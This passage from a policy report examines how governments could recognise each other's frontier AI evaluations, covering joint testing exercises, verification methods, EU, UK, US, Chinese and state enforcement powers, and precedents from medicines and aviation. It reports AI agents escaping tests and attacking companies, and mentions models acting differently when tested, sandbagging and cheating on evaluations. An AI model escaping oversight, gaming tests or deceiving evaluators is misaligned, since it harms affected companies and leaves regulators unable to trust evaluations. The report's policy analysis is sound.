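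In the third exercise, members tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The UK, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The main lesson for comparing results was that small changes in an evaluation's design can significantly affect them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), has appendices on prompt variations and on bugs in the virtual machines (simulated computers) used for the hacking tests. Two institutes could therefore get different scores for the same model because their instructions differed by a sentence or because one of them had a software fault.

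Nine members joined the third exercise, but the European Commission says that only three, including its AI Office, ran the hacking tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records separately who designed the tests and who ran the models in all three exercises. A recognition agreement would need to make the same distinction, because a government that only supplied translations cannot vouch for the results of a hacking test.

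The United States did not take part in the third exercise, which was published about six weeks after Lutnick replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI. The second exercise's report on languages does not list the United States either, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* counts it as absent only from the third, so it may have joined the second exercise's cybersecurity tests. The timing suggests that the new administration was less interested in joint testing, though other explanations are possible. The United States stayed in the network, and CAISI hosted its December 2025 meeting in San Diego.

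By November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* had found no later published exercise by the network, so its members have apparently not published a joint test of a model as capable at hacking as Mythos. Smaller groups have continued the work. During the third exercise, members noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when not under attack. Singapore and South Korea followed this up in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) with 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. In May 2026, the British and Australian institutes agreed to work together on evaluation practice and share research findings, according to UK AISI.

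### The guidance of July 2026

The network completed its first best-practice guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul, and the Australian Department of Industry published it on 24 July in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It covers tests that software can score without a person judging each answer. Much of the advice is about keeping records. Testers should save the model's inputs and outputs, the exact version of the test code and every setting, because nobody may be able to interpret or repeat the test without them.

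Testers often adjust their instructions until a model performs well. If they do this with the same questions they use for the final score, they may find instructions that suit those questions and little else. NAAIMES also recommends setting aside a few questions for first experiments, using most of the others for adjustments, and keeping perhaps 20 to 30 percent for the final test. A foreign regulator should ask whether the testers kept these sets separate, because the score alone doesn't show this.

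The guidance does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, or the interpretation of results. These areas matter most to security officials. The Last Ones is a test of an agent, so it falls outside the guidance. NAAIMES notes that many of the record-keeping recommendations still apply to agents, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network's next guidance will give agents particular attention.

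### From test reports to incident reports

Christoph describes testing as one step in a longer process. An evaluation produces claims about a model's risks. Documentation puts those claims in a form that someone in another country can examine. Incident reports then show what the evaluation missed, so that testers can improve it. Suppose testers find that an agent protects passwords, but companies later report that it copies them into emails to new employees. The testers can add that situation to their next test.

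Most of this chain depends on countries describing their tests and incidents in the same way. Christoph therefore proposes that the EU AI Office adopt a standard evaluation summary. It would identify the model and the evaluator, and describe the evaluator's access, the methods used to bring out the model's abilities, the statistics, the hazards covered and the known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the test met the regulator's requirements without ordering another. The Mythos results suggest that the summary should also state the token budget and whether the safeguards were on, neither of which his list expressly mentions.

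His proposal would standardise the report but leave testers free to use different methods. This is sensible because two methods may find different dangers. His economic argument is that if one set of documents satisfies several governments, developers will prefer to prepare that set, and the format can spread without a treaty. But he concedes that countries with ambitions to build their own AI industries may want their own system even if it costs more. A shared format also does little to reassure a regulator who suspects the testers left something out.

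The last step, using incident data to improve tests, is the weakest. Christoph points out that aviation and medicine do this, but that no comparable system yet connects AI incidents with evaluations. Reports from the US–China incident channel would also be hard to use this way, since neither side has said what a report should contain.

Different parts of this work may need different amounts of cooperation. *Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), divides possible relations between the EU AI Office and UK AISI into four levels. In collaboration, the two bodies work on a problem together. In coordination, they work separately but adjust their work to fit, for instance by agreeing who tests which model. In communication, they tell each other about their work, such as incidents reported at home, without expecting the other to change anything. In separation,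 they work alone because the subject is too sensitive, their priorities differ or cooperation would take too many resources.

The brief treats mutual recognition of evaluation results as a form of collaboration, which it recommends for subjects that are not very sensitive. It puts pre-release tests of serious national-security threats under separation, so the results that governments could most easily recognise would be those that matter least in an emergency.

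UK AISI's Mythos report shows a way around part of this problem. It gives the score, the token budget and a general description of the attack, but no instructions for attacking a real company. The AI Office has also become a more capable partner since the brief appeared in March 2025. It had not carried out any technical evaluations of its own then, but four months later it was one of the three members that had run the hacking tests in the third joint exercise.

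Thurnherr and colleagues also allow each side to set its own risk thresholds. The UK and the EU could agree that a model succeeds in 30 percent of attacks and still disagree about whether that is too many. They can settle the success rate together because it is a question of measurement, but how much risk to accept is a political decision.

### What testers can share without helping an attacker

A detailed report can itself be dangerous. It may contain questions about making weapons, working jailbreaks or a developer's trade secrets. ISED recommends openness by default, with different amounts of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as members of the network, and for the developer, who needs to know about vulnerabilities in order to fix them. Its advice suggests roughly this division:

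| Evidence | The public | Trusted foreign testers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version, settings, number of attempts, score and uncertainty | Yes | Yes |
| How the testers built and checked the test | In general terms | In more detail |
| Questions and answers about making weapons | No | Only after vetting, if they need them |
| Working jailbreaks | No | Over a secure channel |

Rivals can read anything that is public. A government faces a harder decision about how much further to cooperate with a rival in private. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks: cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

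Some researchers think it is harder to cooperate on evaluations than on protocols, the agreed procedures for testing and reporting. Testers have to bring out a model's best performance, and their techniques for doing so can also make the model more useful to its owner. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and some developers later built it into their products. A rival could similarly use techniques from a hacking test to improve its own hacking model. Even sharing a test without its answers can be risky, because developers can use it to measure their progress towards the dangerous ability being tested.

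A protocol usually avoids this problem because it can consist of what both sides already know. Two rivals could agree to report the token budget, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards without giving each other the test. Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Each country benefited if the other avoided an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

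Allies have more to gain from sharing the tests themselves, but they too can start with subjects that involve few secrets. Bucknall and colleagues mention, for example, a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. Testing in several languages is particularly suitable because each country has speakers and cultural knowledge that the others lack.

### How to check a report without seeing everything

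When details of a test are withheld, the recipient has to trust that the testers did what they claim. Verification techniques are meant to reduce the trust required. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes several, which are at very different stages of development.

| Technique | What it could establish | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits by people | Whether a developer followed the required tests | In use, but auditors need access and some trust |
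| Confidential computing | That agreed code produced a score, without revealing the model or the test | Available for some purposes on recent chips |
| Power and data monitors added to existing hardware | How much energy the chips use and how they communicate | Proposed; cannot show what the chips are calculating |
| Checks built into new chips | Potentially any property of a calculation | Experts disagree about whether it is possible |

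Confidential computing is the technique most relevant to mutual recognition. A developer would supply the model, a foreign institute would supply the questions, and both would inspect the code that runs the test. A protected part of a chip would then run the test and release only the result. The institute would not get the weights, and the developer would not see the questions, so it could not train its next model on them. But the board warns that the protection may fail against an attacker with a state's resources. The technique is therefore better suited to use between Britain and the EU than between the United States and China.

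The board reports estimates for checks that would work between rival states, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even on optimistic assumptions, it expects governments would have to start with simpler methods, such as developer reports and records that are hard to falsify.

One such record could be a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a model's weights. The developer could calculate it when the testers finish, and a regulator could later compare it with the fingerprint of the released version to check whether it is the model that the institute tested. Any change to the weights would produce a different code. The fingerprint would not reveal changes to safeguards outside the weights, such as the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5, so the developer would have to record those separately.

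None of these techniques can confirm that a model is safe. The board notes that researchers cannot yet examine the inner workings of a frontier model well enough to verify them to another party. Even if a government is certain that an institute ran the agreed test on the right model, the test itself may be a poor one.

### Is the science good enough to rely on?

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD, describes an emerging consensus across countries that current evaluations fall short. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.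 Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

Testers also work under time pressure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the reason, so a foreign regulator can give the result less weight. But Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency in the field is poor overall.

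These are strong reasons not to let one government's test settle whether a model is safe everywhere, but weaker reasons to ignore a test that finds a danger. Deliberate underperformance could not explain how Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack. Cheating could, for example if the model found a solution file that the testers had left on the network, but the testers can check the logs for this. Once they have ruled out cheating, even three successes in ten attempts show that the model can carry out that attack under those conditions.

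Failing a test proves much less than passing one. The first Mythos checkpoint could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI cautioned at the time that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. A foreign regulator who took the failure as a sign of safety would have been wrong about the newer checkpoint, which had the same name.

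Reassuring results are still useful. Mallen thinks evaluators have fairly strong evidence, from more than one test, that current models do not cheat on their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. That conclusion does not cover later models. A regulator could reasonably act on a foreign warning after checking the logs, but should want several different tests of the exact model version before accepting a foreign assurance. The legal weight each should carry depends on the terms of the recognition agreement.

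## What each government can require and punish under its own law

A regulator that believes a foreign report that a model is dangerous still needs legal power to act on it. The European Commission could demand that the developer withdraw the model and could fine it for refusing, while UK AISI could only ask the developer to withdraw it.

The table compares the regimes as of early December 2026. The US federal government has two rows because its testing is voluntary but its export controls are mandatory.

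| Regime | Covered models | Information duties | Power to test | Power to stop a release | Penalties | Voluntary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Documentation, risk assessments, incident reports | Yes, including access to source code | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but the Code of Practice is |
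| UK | Models that developers submit | None specific to frontier AI | By agreement | None | None specific to frontier AI | Yes |
| US federal testing | Models that developers submit | None specific to frontier AI | By agreement | None | None | Yes |
| US export controls | Models that Commerce decides need a licence | Licence applications | None | Can block foreigners' access | Fines and prison | No |
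| California, New York and Illinois | Large developers' frontier models | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Illinois requires outside audits from 2028 | None in California | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| China | Generative AI services for the mainland public | Security assessments, filings, training data | Officials can inspect training data and algorithms | Can suspend a service | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws | No, but Framework 3.0 is |

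### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act covers many models that are well below the frontier. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Its developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

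The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The developer must then also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission counts chemical and biological incidents, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation among these risks. These risks cover much more than the secret American benchmark under Executive Order 14409, which assesses hacking.

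Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission usually starts by asking for documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets it demand a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance.

If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access, which can include the source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of outside experts. This wording suggests that other evidence, such as a warning from CAISI or UK AISI, could also prompt an evaluation.

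A more detailed regulation on these evaluations came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would let the Commission ask for a model's weights as well. With the weights, European testers could run white-box tests that developers rarely let outsiders run.

*Article 93* lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The article does not expressly require an evaluation before these stronger measures, so the Commission might be able to act on a foreign test in an emergency. It would probably still want its own evidence in case the developer went to court. A recall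 would achieve little for an open model.

A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, so enforcement depends heavily on the threat of fines. Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, and also for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

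### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how to do it, which the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides. Developers can sign the Code or show that they comply in some other way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but has to work out its own method of proving compliance. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company has made under the Code.

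*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework for identifying and handling these risks and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before it releases a model, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, the measures against them and any outside evaluations. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access and report serious incidents quickly, for example within two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure.

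The developer also defines its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, though it has to justify its criteria. The AI Office can therefore tell fairly easily whether the developer exceeded its own limit, but has a much harder time showing that the limit was too high.

The Code gives foreign testers a small role. When signatories list possible risks, they are supposed to use officially endorsed information from the international network of testing institutes.

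### Four months of European enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because his firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office.

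More than 30 companies received questions because they had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Separate requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said that companies' warnings about their own products could be partly marketing, but that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

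The hardest questions concern AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked other companies. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about their first incidents before making them public. But on 6 November the AI Office asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

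ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the reason Virkkunen gave journalists in Lisbon. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report incidents does not help when the company has not noticed them.

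On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

Any such case may depend on the Act's exemptions for research, because the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment. If a court disagreed, the AI Office might have strong powers over the models that companies sell but rather weak ones over their laboratory work.

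In an open letter, several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask the EU to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those claims, such as how much computing power a developer used.

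### Testing by agreement in Britain

Britain has no statute on the development of frontier AI. UK AISI had no legal power to require testing of Mythos 5.1, or to order a developer to delay a release if it found a serious danger in a model.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that UK AISI should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. The concern is reasonable, since engineers may talk more openly to a tester who cannot fine their employer, and foreign governments may find a purely scientific office easier to believe. But UK AISI can remain a tester while another authority has the power to compel access. The Tony Blair Institute itself discusses a narrow frontier-safety bill that would leave details such as model access to competent authorities.

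On 4 December 2026, King Charles and AI companies launched the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. Under the ten principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must stay in control of it.

LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. However, IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) states that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and none of the reports mentions a penalty for companies that break them.

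British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use his country's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. He told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of the technology, but for now he has no statute to enforce this in Britain.

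### American testing and export controls

CAISI's testing is voluntary too. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in November that Congress had passed none of the proposals for compulsory audits, incident reports or shutdown powers. LaCasse calls the new deadlines in the White House accord binding, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them.

US export controls are compulsory. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. The penalties for individuals are harsher than any in the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

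Export controls punish something different, however, because they determine who may receive a technology. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted only foreigners' access. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans without fixing the weakness that worried officials, and the order would not have stopped an American criminal from using the model against an American hospital.

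The federal government therefore has a testing programme it cannot enforce and a powerful sanction designed for another purpose. In an open letter on 4 December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress for a standalone AI regulator to enforce rules on major developers, which would be one way to close this gap.

### Duties under state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

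The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company does not follow its own framework. As under the EU's Code, the company writes that framework itself. The act does not let officials test a model or block its release.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further on verification. Tam reports that it will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law that covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

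The fines are small for the largest developers. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. A lawsuit could still hurt such a company, because the attorney general might obtain internal documents and customers would read about them. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that several American states were already investigating the escaped agents.

### China's binding rules and its guidance

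Chinese law gives the government considerable power over companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst who founded Hello China Tech, explained the rules to The Indian Express. Some requirements, including certain security assessments and filings, can apply before launch. Others, such as controlling content and labelling AI-generated material, continue afterwards. Officials can also inspect a service's training data and algorithms.

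These duties come from China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. The authorities can warn a provider or order it to correct a violation. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also impose fines under the country's cybersecurity and data laws.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued by China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260), covers dangers much closer to those that worry American developers, such as models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

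China's compulsory rules apply mainly to services, while the framework covers much of what can go wrong in a laboratory. The Interim Measures exclude research that does not lead to a public service. If a Chinese agent escaped from an internal test and attacked a foreign company, prosecutors could presumably use ordinary computer-crime law, but these AI rules would be of little help.

Open models are another gap. Zhao said that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A Chinese developer that releases weights for anyone in the world to run could therefore have fewer obligations than a company that puts a simple chatbot on its website.

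### Who can afford to test

The power to demand access to a model is of little use to an authority that cannot test it well. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, while Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million without giving a source. Both accounts imply that UK AISI has six to eight times as much, or roughly $80 million to $90 million.

The difference is even larger relative to the number of models each country produces. Lee and Hedlin cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in the previous year and one from British developers. Even on the higher figure, CAISI's budget is about $250,000 per notable American model. The comparison is crude because many of those models need little testing, and UK AISI spends much of its effort on American models too. CAISI can also draw on other agencies, including the NSA, whose spending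 is not in its budget.

UK AISI has a larger budget than the AI Office but cannot compel anyone. The AI Office can demand a model's source code, but it has only recently begun to build its testing capacity. According to Mätzler, it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support that work. British test results could save the office a great deal of effort.

Any test results the Commission uses against a developer would have to be ones the developer can answer. Before the Commission fines a company, it must send its preliminary findings to the company and hear its reply, and the new regulation also covers access to the case file. A secret American report would be hard to use in such a case. The Commission could protect trade secrets, but it could hardly expect a developer to defend itself without a description of the test.

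### Should each government punish under its own law?

The basic argument for leaving enforcement to each government is that the amount of risk people should accept from AI is a political choice. Voters in California may tolerate a model that French voters would not, and both can vote out the politicians who made the decision. An international regulator would have to pick one limit for everybody, and neither electorate could remove the regulator.

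National governments also have courts that can correct their mistakes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. In the United States, Legion LegalTech could challenge the export order against Anthropic even though Commerce had never published it. Countries could create a new international court for AI disputes, but they would first have to agree on its judges and the law it would apply, which might take too long given how quickly AI is changing.

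Governments can also impose serious penalties. The Commission can threaten to cut off a developer's access to the whole EU market, and American prosecutors can threaten its executives with prison. An international body without police or a market of its own would have to ask governments to impose such penalties.

The main weakness is that a government may not want to punish a favoured domestic company because it depends on the company for tax revenue, military technology or national prestige. The US government, for example, reportedly uses Mythos for intelligence work and wants American AI to lead the world. French politicians have similar hopes for Mistral, which the AI Office also has to supervise.

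This kind of favouritism is hard to prove. When a regulator never opens a case, there is usually no decision to read or challenge, as there would be after a fine, and outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator was protecting the company, lacked staff or found nothing wrong. Governments can also treat a company harshly because of a political quarrel, and some foreign officials may suspect that the American order against Anthropic was an example.

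Foreign regulators provide a partial check. The same American models are sold in Europe, so the European Commission can investigate OpenAI even if the US federal government does not. State attorneys general can also investigate the company within the United States.

But enforcing rules against foreign companies can cause political conflict with their home governments. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission might hesitate to fine OpenAI if it expects new tariffs in return. If it does fine OpenAI, the American government may call the fine protectionist, and that accusation will be more convincing if European developers never receive similar scrutiny.

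The nonprofits that wrote to the Commission before enforcement began argued that the regime's credibility depends on the Commission using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those nonprofits, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models without waiting for a major incident. Four months later, the Commission had publicly confirmed only information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Such requests are a normal first step in an investigation, so it is too early to call the Commission timid.

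Independent evidence would make favouritism harder to hide. Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry body or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors of American AI companies, so that the auditors do not depend on the companies they examine. A government could still ignore a damning audit, but if foreign regulators had the same audit, they would know what the government had ignored and could use their own laws against any model on sale in their countries. They would have much less power over a model that its developer used only at home.

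## What earlier recognition agreements achieved in medicines, aviation and security products

In 1998 the European Union and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. They did not start doing so until November 2017. One obstacle was the reluctance of American regulators to accept foreign safety checks.

### Why much of the 1998 agreement stalled

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, recreational boats, medicine factories and medical devices. Each side would accept the other's test results but keep its own rules.

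Regulators kept considerable safeguards. Each sector began with a transition period for building confidence, and either side could block the move to full recognition by documenting that the other had not met the conditions. A government that doubted a foreign laboratory could challenge it and have it suspended if the joint committees did not settle the matter within about 20 days. Regulators could also remove a dangerous product from the market immediately, as long as they explained why within 15 days.

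According to *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005), trade officials led the talks on the overall framework and pushed harder for an agreement than the regulators did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees workplace safety, negotiated the annexes for their own sectors but then obstructed implementation where they thought it might compromise their missions. Their caution is understandable, because if a badly inspected European factory had shipped a contaminated drug, Congress would have called on the FDA rather than the trade officials to explain.

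The FDA acknowledges that the United States and Europe never fully implemented the medicines annex of their agreement. In medical devices, officials from both sides were still writing annual reports on the transition in December 2002, four years after the agreement took effect.

Hardly anyone in the United States wanted the electrical safety annex, which also held it back. American manufacturers could already sell most electrical products in Europe without an outside test, so they gained nothing from recognition. Laboratories that OSHA had already approved would have faced new European competitors. With no American industry pressing OSHA to accept European laboratories, the annex stalled, and by May 2002 the EU was reportedly preparing to withdraw from it.

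The European Commission later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations that their electrical goods were safe, as the EU does. OSHA (2010) refused, citing European studies in which nearly half of the light fittings tested had serious technical hazards and 58 percent of extension-cord sets were unsafe enough to justify a sales ban or recall. Those figures overstate the general problem because the inspectors had picked products already known for poor compliance, but nobody gave OSHA data showing that the usual rate was low.

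OSHA's other reasons were its limited powers and the cost. It can fine an employer for using unsafe equipment, but it did not think it could recall the equipment or stop a manufacturer from making it. It estimated that policing manufacturers' declarations would cost $360 million a year, compared with $1 million for its existing programme of independent laboratories. The same dispute could easily arise over frontier AI, because most current rules rely on developers to assess their own models.

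Recognition went better in telecommunications, where the industry wanted it. From 1998 the Federal Communications Commission let private laboratories certify equipment that previously only the commission could certify. European officials had doubted that American regulators could vouch for the country's scattered private laboratories, so NIST set up a programme to oversee them.

In 2004 the Commission concluded that agreements of the 1998 type had proved unattainable, and that recognition should rest on common rules or on rules that both sides had found equivalent. Nicolaidis and Shaffer explain that without either, a laboratory has to learn two sets of rules and a manufacturer may have to pay for two sets of tests, even if one laboratory performs both.

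### How medicine regulators assessed one another

*Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) replaced the old medicines annex with one that required each authority to examine the other before relying on it. The EU would decide whether the FDA was "equivalent", and the FDA would decide whether each European authority was "capable", but neither finding required identical procedures.

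Each national authority in the EU had to send the FDA evidence that included four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors who wrote them, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire and the report of an audit that FDA staff could observe. The FDA had 70 days from receiving the translated documents to reach a decision. It committed two teams to the work, so it could assess two countries at a time.

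Recognition could begin once the FDA had approved eight authorities, and it began on 1 November 2017. The FDA approved the other 20 over the next 20 months, according to the dates in the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The annex was due to lapse on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had received every package on time but had not finished by then. It approved the last authority, Slovakia's, four days before that date. After two decades of delay, the risk of losing the whole arrangement probably helped get the work finished.

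Even now, the two sides rely only on the factual findings in each other's inspection reports. If an Italian inspector reports that a factory near Milan failed to keep a production line sterile, the FDA accepts that finding but decides for itself whether to block the factory's drugs. It also decides for itself whether to approve each drug.

The FDA can reject an inspection report if, for example, it finds inconsistencies in the report or defects in the product. It can also suspend recognition of an entire authority. It can still send its own inspectors to European sites, although the annex treats this as an exception. An audit of each European authority every five to six years keeps the original assessment up to date.

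TACD, an alliance of European and American consumer organisations, had objected to recognition well before this. Its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) argued that recognition would weaken accountability, help companies evade oversight and make standards harder to improve, and that it should never extend to decisions to approve a product. The 2017 annex does not extend recognition to those decisions. It also lets each side tighten its rules after informing and consulting the other, though a regulator might hesitate to do so if it expected to lose recognition.

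Mutual recognition has reduced duplicate inspections and testing of medicines, but it is hard to say by how much. EU countries no longer repeat FDA inspections of American factories, and they expect the FDA not to repeat their inspections of European ones. Since July 2019, European importers have not had to retest each batch of American-made human medicine if the manufacturer tested it in the United States. EMA does not count the inspections avoided, and a simple comparison of inspections before and after 2017 would mislead because the pandemic also stopped many of them.

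Regulators have extended the arrangement slowly. It has covered veterinary medicines since 2023, and since October 2025 European authorities may rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in third countries. It still excludes vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma, although under the annex, the two sides were to consider including them by July 2022. The FDA has separate agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

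The agreement has also held up since the tariffs and the demand for Greenland damaged transatlantic relations. The FDA completed its assessments of European veterinary authorities on 29 May 2026, and inspectors have continued to read each other's reports, as they had for years.

### What happened after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The EU–US aviation safety agreement, in force since 2011, gives the main responsibility for certifying an aircraft to the authority of the country where it is designed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates the certificate, concentrating on whatever is new or especially risky. The roles are reversed for an Airbus. Each side accepts many minor design changes and some standard parts without reviewing them itself. The two authorities built this trust over decades of joint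 work and maintain it by checking samples of each other's work.

EASA validated the 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. EASA followed on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA. In April, EASA said it would let the MAX fly again in Europe only after it had approved Boeing's design changes itself, instead of leaving them to the FAA, and had completed a wider review of the design. It also had to be satisfied that investigators understood the accidents and that pilots had adequate training.

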